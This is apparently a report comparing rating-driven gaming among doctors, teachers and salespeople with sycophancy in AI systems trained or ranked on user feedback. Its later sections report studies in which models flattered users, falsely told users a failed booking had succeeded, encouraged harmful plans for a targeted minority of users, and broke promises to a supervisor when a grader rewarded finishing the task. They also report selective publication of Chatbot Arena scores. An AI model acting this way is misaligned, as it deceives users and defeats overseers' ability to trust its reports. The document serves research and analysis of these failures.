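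It is too early to tell whether the revision has helped. CMS planned to start publishing the new measures in October 2026 (Kovanda, 2026, in *CAHPS Insider*), and 2028 will be the first year in which hospitals' performance on them counts towards payment (PRC's *HCAHPS Survey Changes for January 2025*).

The University of Oregon changed its student form more radically. Two students and the economist Bill Harbaugh found that students there who took a prerequisite with a highly rated professor tended to do worse in the next course, as at the Air Force Academy (Doerer, 2019, *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How*). In 2019 the university replaced its one-to-five ratings. Students now mark ten elements of teaching as beneficial, neutral or in need of improvement, and explain which helped most and which most needs work (The Daily Emerald's *Student experience surveys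 give qualitative feedback on faculty teaching*).

In early comparisons of the same instructors under the old and new forms, the share of comments about their personal characteristics fell from 21% to 1.5%, according to the University of Oregon's *SES response rates*. That is a large improvement in what students write about, but it doesn't show that the new form identifies better teachers. At the Air Force Academy, specific questions did no better than overall ones. Oregon is still studying whether the new form reduces bias against particular groups of instructors.

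Few students filled in the survey at first. In spring 2025 the university began releasing grades a day early to students who completed it or actively declined it. The response rate barely changed that term, going from 25.8% to 26.1%, but it reached 49.3% in the autumn (The Daily Emerald's *Student experience survey sees significant increase in response rates*). Students may have needed a term to hear about the offer.

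### Who answers, and how

A hospital that copied car dealers' methods to raise its HCAHPS scores would break Medicare's rules. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) forbids staff to wear buttons with "Always" or "10" on them, offer any incentive for taking part in the survey, or tell patients that the hospital hopes for a 10. Staff may ask patients how to improve their stay, but may not ask them to rate it from 0 to 10 before they leave.

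Hospitals also have little control over who receives the survey. Nearly all send a list of discharged patients to an outside firm, which draws the random sample. In the second quarter of 2025, 18 approved firms handled 99.98% of surveys, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026). A hospital that leaves patients off the list must report how many and why. The staff who treated a patient aren't supposed to find out whether that patient answered, so patients have less reason to fear an angry phone call. Hospitals normally need at least 300 completed surveys a year, enough that one furious patient hardly affects the score.

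These rules prevent the crudest methods, but a nurse who quietly asks for top marks is hard to catch. The survey firm also depends on the hospital for business, although CMS inspects its work.

How a firm contacts patients affects how many answer. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* analyses a randomised trial that CMS ran in 2021 with 36,001 patients from 46 hospitals. The table gives the response rates, from AHRQ (2024), and the share of hospitals using each method in the second quarter of 2025.

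| Method | Response rate in the trial | Share of hospitals using it |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 22% | 43.8% |
| Phone only | 23% | 9.5% |
| Post, then phone | 31% | 0.5% |
| Web, then post | 29% | 42.5% |
| Web, then phone | 30% | 2.5% |
| Web, then post, then phone | 36% | 1.2% |

The most common survey method has the lowest response rate, and hardly any hospitals use the one with the highest. Extra rounds of contact cost money, and hospitals may see little benefit. In another randomised experiment, *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates* (Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues, 2025) found that response rates don't affect hospitals' scores. That is reassuring about the averages, but a survey with few responses can still miss problems that affect small groups of patients.

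Patients also give more positive answers by phone than by mail. CMS already adjusted for this, since otherwise a hospital could raise its score by switching from letters to phone calls. Since 2025 it has also adjusted for whether patients planned their stay, using a method developed in *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration*. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of patients with planned stays and 68% of the others give a rating of 9 or 10. A hospital where 70% of stays are planned would score 76.4%, and one where 30% are planned would score 71.6%, with no difference in quality. The adjustment removes this gap, but it assumes that patients with planned stays are easier to please, when they may also get better care. If every hospital neglected its emergency patients, the adjustment would correct for their lower ratings as if those patients were just harder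 to please.

Hospitals choose their own surveys for emergency patients who go home the same day. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025) compared two methods at one Pennsylvania emergency department. Medical student volunteers surveyed some patients on a tablet before the patients left, while the survey company Press Ganey mailed its usual questionnaire to patients afterwards. Satisfaction with the care team averaged 83.0 out of 100 in person and 74.7 by mail. According to Willner, a five-point difference can move a department 30 places out of 100 in the rankings.

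The gap may come mostly from how the surveys were run and who answered them, rather than from patients remembering their care differently once they get home. Half of the patients whom the volunteers approached refused to take part, and several said this was because they were dissatisfied. If those who refused would have averaged about 66, their absence alone would account for the whole gap. People may also hesitate to criticise a hospital in front of someone who seems to represent it. Only about 3% of patients returned the postal form, so the postal results aren't a reliable benchmark. The questions also differed slightly between the two surveys, and the volunteers left out some types of patient.

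Willner nevertheless suggests that hospitals consider surveying patients in person, partly because it could raise their scores. A department could then rise in the rankings without treating anyone better, at least if its competitors kept surveying by post. In-person surveys would also take a lot of time, since the volunteers spent about an hour and a half per completed survey.

### Lower stakes

Employers can also keep the survey but attach fewer consequences to it. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) says in its policy *Patient Experience of Care Surveys* (2010, revised September 2025) that employers should not use ratings to decide a doctor's bonus or contract renewal. The college argues that doing so could affect how doctors prescribe antibiotics and controlled drugs and how they use scans. It also points out that emergency department surveys usually leave out patients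 admitted to hospital, who are often the sickest and take up most of a doctor's time.

The college has an interest in this position because it represents the doctors whose pay is at stake, but its argument fits the evidence on refused requests. Employers don't have to follow the policy, and no study seems to have compared doctors' prescribing before and after an employer dropped such a bonus.

The college also wants hospitals to compare scores with a fixed standard instead of ranking them. This would stop small differences in score from turning into large changes in rank. But a fixed target can also make a small difference matter too much when a score is close to it, as with the 95% that many car dealerships have to reach.

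Some universities have gone further than hospitals. Lecturers at Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) had brought up student ratings in contract negotiations since 2003, and they filed a grievance in 2009 (Farr, *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*, 2018). In June 2018 an arbitrator ruled that the university could not use ratings to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. Committees could still use them as evidence of students' experience, such as whether a lecturer answered questions promptly (Toronto Metropolitan University, *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey*, 2018).

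The university deleted the question on whether the lecturer was effective overall, replaced the numerical scale with letters and stopped reporting averages. Committees now see how many students chose each answer, which can be more informative than an average. For example, a lecturer who gets only 4s has the same average as one who gets three 5s for every 1, but a quarter of the second lecturer's students are deeply unhappy, which a committee might want to look into. The letters are a weaker safeguard against averaging, because anyone can turn them back into numbers.

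When the university and its lecturers signed a later contract, they had carried out some of the arbitrator's instructions and were still working on others, including guidelines and a review of the questions (Toronto Metropolitan University's *Memorandum of Understanding*). Nobody appears to have measured whether teaching improved.

According to Doerer, the provost of the University of Southern California first banned student ratings as a primary measure in promotion decisions, then softened the ban after lecturers responded. The university moved largely to peer review, in which colleagues observe classes and read course materials, and kept student ratings as one measure of engagement. But in a letter, the provost's office described the evidence for peer review as early and left each school to work out its own system (Bar-Cohen, 2018, *Teaching Evaluations Update*).

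Peer reviews can be too generous too. Some people at Oregon saw their colleagues' reviews as "love letters" that rarely mentioned anything to improve (SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025)). A lecturer who will soon be reviewed by the same colleague has a reason to be kind. Oregon has since introduced templates that require specific examples, which should make empty praise harder to give and save reviewers time.

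*Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency* comes closest to testing the effect of lower stakes in universities. It compared assistant professors who had to earn tenure, partly through student ratings, with others who didn't. Those under the tenure system were less likely to fail students, and their students' average grades in later courses were 0.32 standard deviations lower. This would be expected if the professors were trying to please students. But tenure usually depends on research as well, so they may have spent less time on teaching.

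### Measures that are harder to game

Another approach is to reward results that the people served don't have to rate. Reichheld and colleagues propose using earned growth alongside the Net Promoter Score. It measures growth from returning customers and the people they refer. Companies calculate it from audited revenue, which Harvard Business Review describes as far more resistant than a survey to pleading for good scores and to biased samples.

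Suppose a company took in $100 million last year. This year the same customers spend $95 million and new customers spend $20 million, including $8 million from people who came through a recommendation. Total revenue grows by 15%, but earned growth is only 3%, because it excludes the $12 million from new customers brought in by advertising or discounts.

Begging customers for a ten does not raise this figure, but making subscriptions hard to cancel could. Customers with no alternative will also keep buying even if they are dissatisfied. The company also has to find out which new customers came through a recommendation, probably by asking them, which brings back some of the problems of surveys. The people promoting the measure also designed it, and there seems to be no independent study of whether it leads companies to treat customers better.

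For universities, the equivalent is students' results in follow-on courses. USC's *Faculty Evaluations* (2014) listed a teacher's long-term effect on students among several possible criteria, but the provost's office didn't mention it in its 2018 suggestions. One reason not to use this measure is that an individual teacher's results depend heavily on chance. Teachers' effects on later marks at the Air Force Academy varied by only about 5% of a standard deviation, whereas chance differences between students make the average of a 20-student section vary by about 22%. A university would need results from about 400 students per teacher, or 20 sections, before half of the variation between teachers' results reflected teaching, and from 1,600 before 80% did (a reliability of 0.80). Adjusting for students' earlier marks would reduce the number of students needed, but many lecturers would still come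 up for promotion before the university had enough data.

Follow-on results therefore seem more useful for comparing teaching methods, or for testing a rating form as Oregon did, than for judging one lecturer. If the later course is optional, a teacher could also inflate these results by discouraging weak students from taking it.

Outcome measures are more practical for hospitals because they treat enough patients. In Medicare's overall star rating, patient experience, deaths, safety and readmissions each count for 22%, according to Press Ganey's *2026 Stars and Public Reporting* (2026). As with Medicare's payment programme, this weighting discourages hospitals from sacrificing safety to please patients but doesn't guarantee that care improves. A hospital can also make its results look better by recording patients as sicker than they are.

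### The law on reviews

In October 2024, a rule against deceptive reviews from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came into force. It bans fake reviews, payment conditional on a review being positive or negative, and reviews by company insiders who hide their connection. According to The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it also covers suppressing bad reviews, running supposedly independent review sites and buying fake followers. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026), so a company that paid for 200 five-star reviews could in principle owe over $10 million.

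Enforcement started slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, according to DLA Piper (2025), and had sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. The letters mentioned practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. It alleged that they had rewarded customers for five-star reviews and told employees to post fake ones. In May the federal government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had posted five-star reviews for local repair businesses that didn't exist.

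These cases involve alleged fraud, which is much more serious than a salesperson asking for a ten. The rule still lets businesses offer a discount for a review as long as it doesn't have to be positive, though the discount may make customers more generous. It covers reviews that other consumers read, so it probably doesn't apply to a carmaker's private survey. Even for public reviews, a company can still ask for five stars if it doesn't pay for them. There seems to be no study yet of whether the rule has made ratings more accurate.

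## What has happened when AI systems were trained or ranked on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. This is the best-known case in which user ratings seem to have made an AI system worse. Much of what is known about the cause comes from two posts by OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update

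ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT added these ratings to its reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. Other signals cover qualities such as correctness and safety. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data.

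Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can be enough to cause this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer comes out 0.4 points ahead, and training favours candour. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training favours flattery. (These numbers are invented.)

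OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model, and these users liked it. But a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its answers are better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

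The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over such behaviour even if user tests looked good.

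The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed. Neither post reports results for a model trained with the thumbs signal but without the other changes. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, reports the most detailed experiments on this. The team tested 11 AI models and found that, on average, they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the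 models sided with them in 51% of cases.

One weakness of the comparison with people is that it counts only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of 3,027 answers to general advice questions did either. The result held when the team counted the other answers in different ways. The models are also old by now. The team tested them between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

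Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference between participants who got a sycophantic reply and those who didn't.

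| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality (points on a 7-point scale) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly, but those who knew it came from an AI were no less influenced by it. Many participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or honest.

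The preference for flattery is modest. Based on the published figures for the live chat, a randomly chosen participant who used the sycophantic version would rate it higher than a randomly chosen participant who used the other version would rate theirs about 59% of the time. Training could still amplify this preference, because it pushes a model towards whatever scores higher, even if the difference is small.

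A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the AI either always approved or always disapproved, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, and they were right to give a low rating to an AI that insisted they hadn't. The live chat therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, which isn't quite the same as preferring bad advice to good. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of whether people prefer bad advice, because the community had judged the person to be wrong, but participants had less at stake in a stranger's quarrel.

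### What people's choices reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had already found signs of this preference in the data that developers use for training. They analysed pairs of answers from which people had picked the more helpful one. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. With the other features held constant, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

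Later work suggests the effect is smaller and more selective than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three sets of human choices between pairs of answers, including the set Sharma's team used. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs the two answers were equally validating. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. For example, if someone correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun, people should prefer the answer that agrees, and a model that learns from this choice isn't learning to flatter.

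Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but the finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's models at the same stage. People often agree with each other in writing, so a model could learn some sycophancy from that text before anyone rates its answers.

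### Sycophancy in current models

How sycophantic current models are depends heavily on the test. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the opinion the user's question implies. Among the newest of its 18 models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero, or almost no change, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the prompts were instructions, every model went along with claims much more readily.

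The best models now show almost no sycophancy on tests like those Sharma's team used, according to *Narration-of-Thought* (2026). The paper still found plenty of sycophancy in Claude Haiku 4.5 using ELEPHANT, a newer test of whether models protect a user's self-image, although it used only ten prompts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes earlier work with ELEPHANT in which researchers presented moral conflicts from each side. In 48% of cases, models told both sides they were right. At least one of those two answers must have been too generous, so the result doesn't depend on judging who was at fault.

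Models can also give in when users repeatedly push back. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images. Sycophancy was worst on questions about medical images, where it appeared in up to 95.7% of the models' written reasoning under this pressure.

These percentages aren't comparable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also warns that researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers, without checking whether people would agree with its judgments. None of these tests shows how much of a model's sycophancy is due to user ratings.

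### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users to see how its behavior changed. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second AI model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

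Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

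Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users respond this way. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Treating the majority well does not reduce the model's reward, so even a small minority is enough for harmful advice to increase it, if the model can identify those users.

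Such behaviour is hard to detect. If the model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, including those from Sharma's team, showed no difference between the model trained with 2% of such users and the original.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then talked more users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

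This is strong evidence that training on flawed ratings can make a model's behaviour worse, because the researchers controlled the ratings and saw the behaviour change. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They also relied on user feedback much more heavily than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, where thumbs ratings were one signal among several. Targeting is less of a danger with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person rating it. But paid raters can still be fooled. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which preference training taught models to convince human raters that wrong answers were right.

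### Picking the winner on a public ranking

Developers can also use ratings to choose between finished models. The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with essentially the same formula developers use to fit reward models. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

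*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by user votes, and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they began investigating after Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few votes.

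Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. To show how noisy the scores are, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best would score, on average, about 21 points too high through luck alone. That adds only about 3 votes in 100, but it can matter near the top of the ranking.

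LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the copies was within the margin of error. This is true, but a company exploits exactly this kind of luck when it picks the best of many scores. LMArena's stronger point is that the advantage disappears as people cast new votes after the release. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, since more votes shrink the margin of error. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It also says private testing is open to every developer. After the criticism, it promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

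The operators add that choosing between versions that really differ helps companies find their best model. This is a good defence if voters prefer the better model, but not if a version wins by being more agreeable. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 that the operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and then added the publicly available version separately. People who had chosen Llama 4 because of its ranking would have been using a different model from the one that earned it.

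Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the site helps a model in general. As they raised the share of such data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI, not people, judged this test, so the result may not hold for the site's ranking.

### Learning what the grader wants

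A model that gives good answers in training may have learned to do what users want or to do what earns a high score. These look the same as long as the scoring is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader gave higher scores to one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy uses the style its documents linked to the grader more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader more than the users.

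Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents described a conflict between the grader and either users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users and the leadership. This suggests that the model became more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to the content of the documents.

The researchers then tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

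| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Reading that the grader valued honesty largely stopped it from breaking them.

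When the researchers tried the method on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, it wrongly suggested on three of four tests that the model slightly favoured the grader. A constant bias of this kind wouldn't explain why the late version differed so much from the early one, but the evidence for that change comes from a single training run. The grader was an automated program that checks code, so the study doesn't show that training on human ratings has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may instead rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, without reasoning about who is scoring it.

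## Which lessons carry over from doctors, teachers and salespeople to AI

The evidence from medicine, education and business suggests a simple argument about AI:

1. People can't judge some of what matters in the answers they rate.
2. Training rewards a model for high ratings.
3. A model can get higher ratings without giving better answers.
4. Training on ratings will therefore make the answers worse.

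*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) makes this argument about targets of all kinds. For example, when England set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Thomas and Uminsky expect AI to make such problems worse, because training a model means improving its score on a measure. But the hospitals' target wasn't an approval rating, and a patient survey helped to expose the gaming. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

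Even if the first three statements are true, the answers won't necessarily get worse. In the worked example of the two doctors, paying for ratings improved the less diligent doctor's care because the extra effort outweighed the misdirected effort. A model that hasn't yet had preference training also has a lot of room to improve. According to RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, pushing up the reward model's score first makes a model better at its real purpose and later makes it worse. The argument is therefore a stronger case against giving ratings more weight in a model that is already good than against using them at all.

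### Whether the premises hold for AI

Ratings of AI conversations give direct evidence that users can't always judge how an answer affects them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average in conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written, because many of them regretted it.

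People marked the AI down for harm they had noticed but not for harm they hadn't, as we would expect with a credence good. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of noticed harm, which makes low ratings in those cases unsurprising. Also, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

For other tasks the user is a good judge. A programmer can see whether the code runs, and a birthday poem is good if the person who asked for it likes it. Chatbot Arena's operators, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is true for tasks like the poem, but not for tax advice, which users may like without being able to tell whether it is correct.

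The second premise can still hold even though a model has no income to protect. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call this a "seemingly critical difference" from human workers, who have interests of their own, but argue that it matters less than it seems because the reward a designer writes down is rarely exactly what the designer wants. Training also changes the model directly, making high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model cares about money, whereas a nurse has to hear about Medicare's payment scheme, care about it and decide to act differently.

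The income motive carries over to AI because developers need customers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that technology companies have structural incentives to pursue engagement and satisfaction, even when these conflict with a duty to the user.

The third premise is the easiest to support. When simulated users couldn't see that a booking had failed, a model trained on their ratings learned to tell them it had succeeded.

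### Reasons to expect a worse result in AI

Training is much more thorough than a person responding to a bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how it can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong habit. In the simplest case, the reward model gives every answer that agrees with a mistaken user one score and every answer that corrects the user another. Then:

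odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is how many more points agreement earns, and β is how much weight training gives to reward relative to keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 59% of the time, about as strong a preference as in the live-chat experiment on flattery. That corresponds to a gap of 0.36 points. If the model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, the formula gives these results:

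| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 90% |

How often a model agrees to begin with matters as much as the pressure. A model that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would still agree only 0.6% of the time at a pressure of 5. The doctors are similar, since a bonus has little effect on someone who would almost never consider the bad option. Shapira and colleagues often found that the reward favoured agreement, and this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

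Searching through many answers also makes extreme errors more likely to matter. A patient can give a doctor at most five stars, but a reward model's score has no such limit. If the reward model occasionally overrates a bad answer by a huge amount, training may push the AI toward that answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the harmful form of Goodhart's law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in.

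Another reason for concern is that human workers can fall back on norms when their incentives are badly designed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it would bring blame, guilt or the loss of the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, whose rewards can't cover every situation either.

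Some writers use this difference to reject the comparison between chatbots and professionals. In Psychiatric Times' *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), three psychiatrists argue that health professionals try to protect patients while chatbots serve their companies' revenue. In the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, the lawyer Bryan Rotella says that licensed professionals are sometimes obliged to say no. He describes an insurer's lawsuit over a woman who had settled a disability claim and then asked a chatbot whether her lawyer had been gaslighting her. The chatbot allegedly said yes and drafted motions for her, and 74 filings and about $300,000 in costs followed.

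These writers are right that a chatbot can't lose a licence, but they overstate the contrast with doctors. The psychiatrists say that when doctors have harmed patients, it was almost always through ignorance or excessive zeal. Yet some doctors have admitted that satisfaction surveys led them to prescribe drugs they felt were inappropriate, so a licence doesn't always prevent such prescribing. The law could also put duties on the company instead of the chatbot. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, even if no one is harmed.

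Another difference is the number of people affected. Video doctors differed widely in how often they prescribed antibiotics, so a patient could avoid a bad prescriber by choosing another doctor. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, it changed the default model for all ChatGPT users. If one visit or conversation in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a doctor with 5,000 visits a year has two or three such cases a year, while a chatbot with 100 million conversations a week has 50,000 a week. On the other hand, a flaw that affects everyone is easier to notice than one doctor's bad habit.

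The reassuring results from hospitals may be weak evidence about AI. Medicare's payments were small and barely raised patients' ratings, whereas preference training changes models' responses. In this respect, a developer who relies heavily on ratings is more like a car dealership, where a few rating points can decide a large part of someone's pay.

### Reasons to expect a better result

Developers can correct mistakes much faster than governments. CMS took about three years to stop paying for pain scores after the American Medical Association objected, while OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. This speed helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI's user tests had looked good.

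Developers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same three emergency cases, 75 conversations each, whereas a hospital can't send the same patient to 19 doctors who have never seen the case before. A developer could also train two copies of a model, identical except that one learns from user ratings, and compare their answers to the same questions. This would directly test whether rewarding approval lowers quality, which hardly any study of doctors or teachers has done.

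People other than users can judge AI. For *LearnLM* (2024), a version of Google's Gemini for education, teaching experts rated which of two AI tutors taught better. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) notes that it isn't clear whether learners, educators or both should provide such ratings. In the Harvard physics experiment, students felt they had learned less in the classes that taught them more, which is a good reason not to rely on learners alone. But a fluent explanation can mislead experts too, so testing what learners remember would be better still.

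Some tasks can be graded without anyone's opinion, because a program can run code or check a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a checker rewards a wrong answer, that is an error in the checker, not a bias people have passed on. Developers can correct the checker, but the work on OpenAI's o3 suggests that a model can still learn to score well with an automated grader at the expense of honesty.

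Developers who do use ratings can adjust them. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.36 points for answers that agree with a mistaken user. To apply it, a developer would need to recognise when the user is mistaken, which is hardest on the questions that raters can't judge. Even so, this adjustment is more precise than anything a hospital can do when a patient rates a doctor higher for prescribing an antibiotic.

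Training on stated principles as well as ratings may also help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over users' judgements or decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made little difference to how often this happened. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had suggested a strong preference for such answers. The reward model's scores showed no such strong preference, but they didn't correct the problem either.

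### Matching the mechanisms

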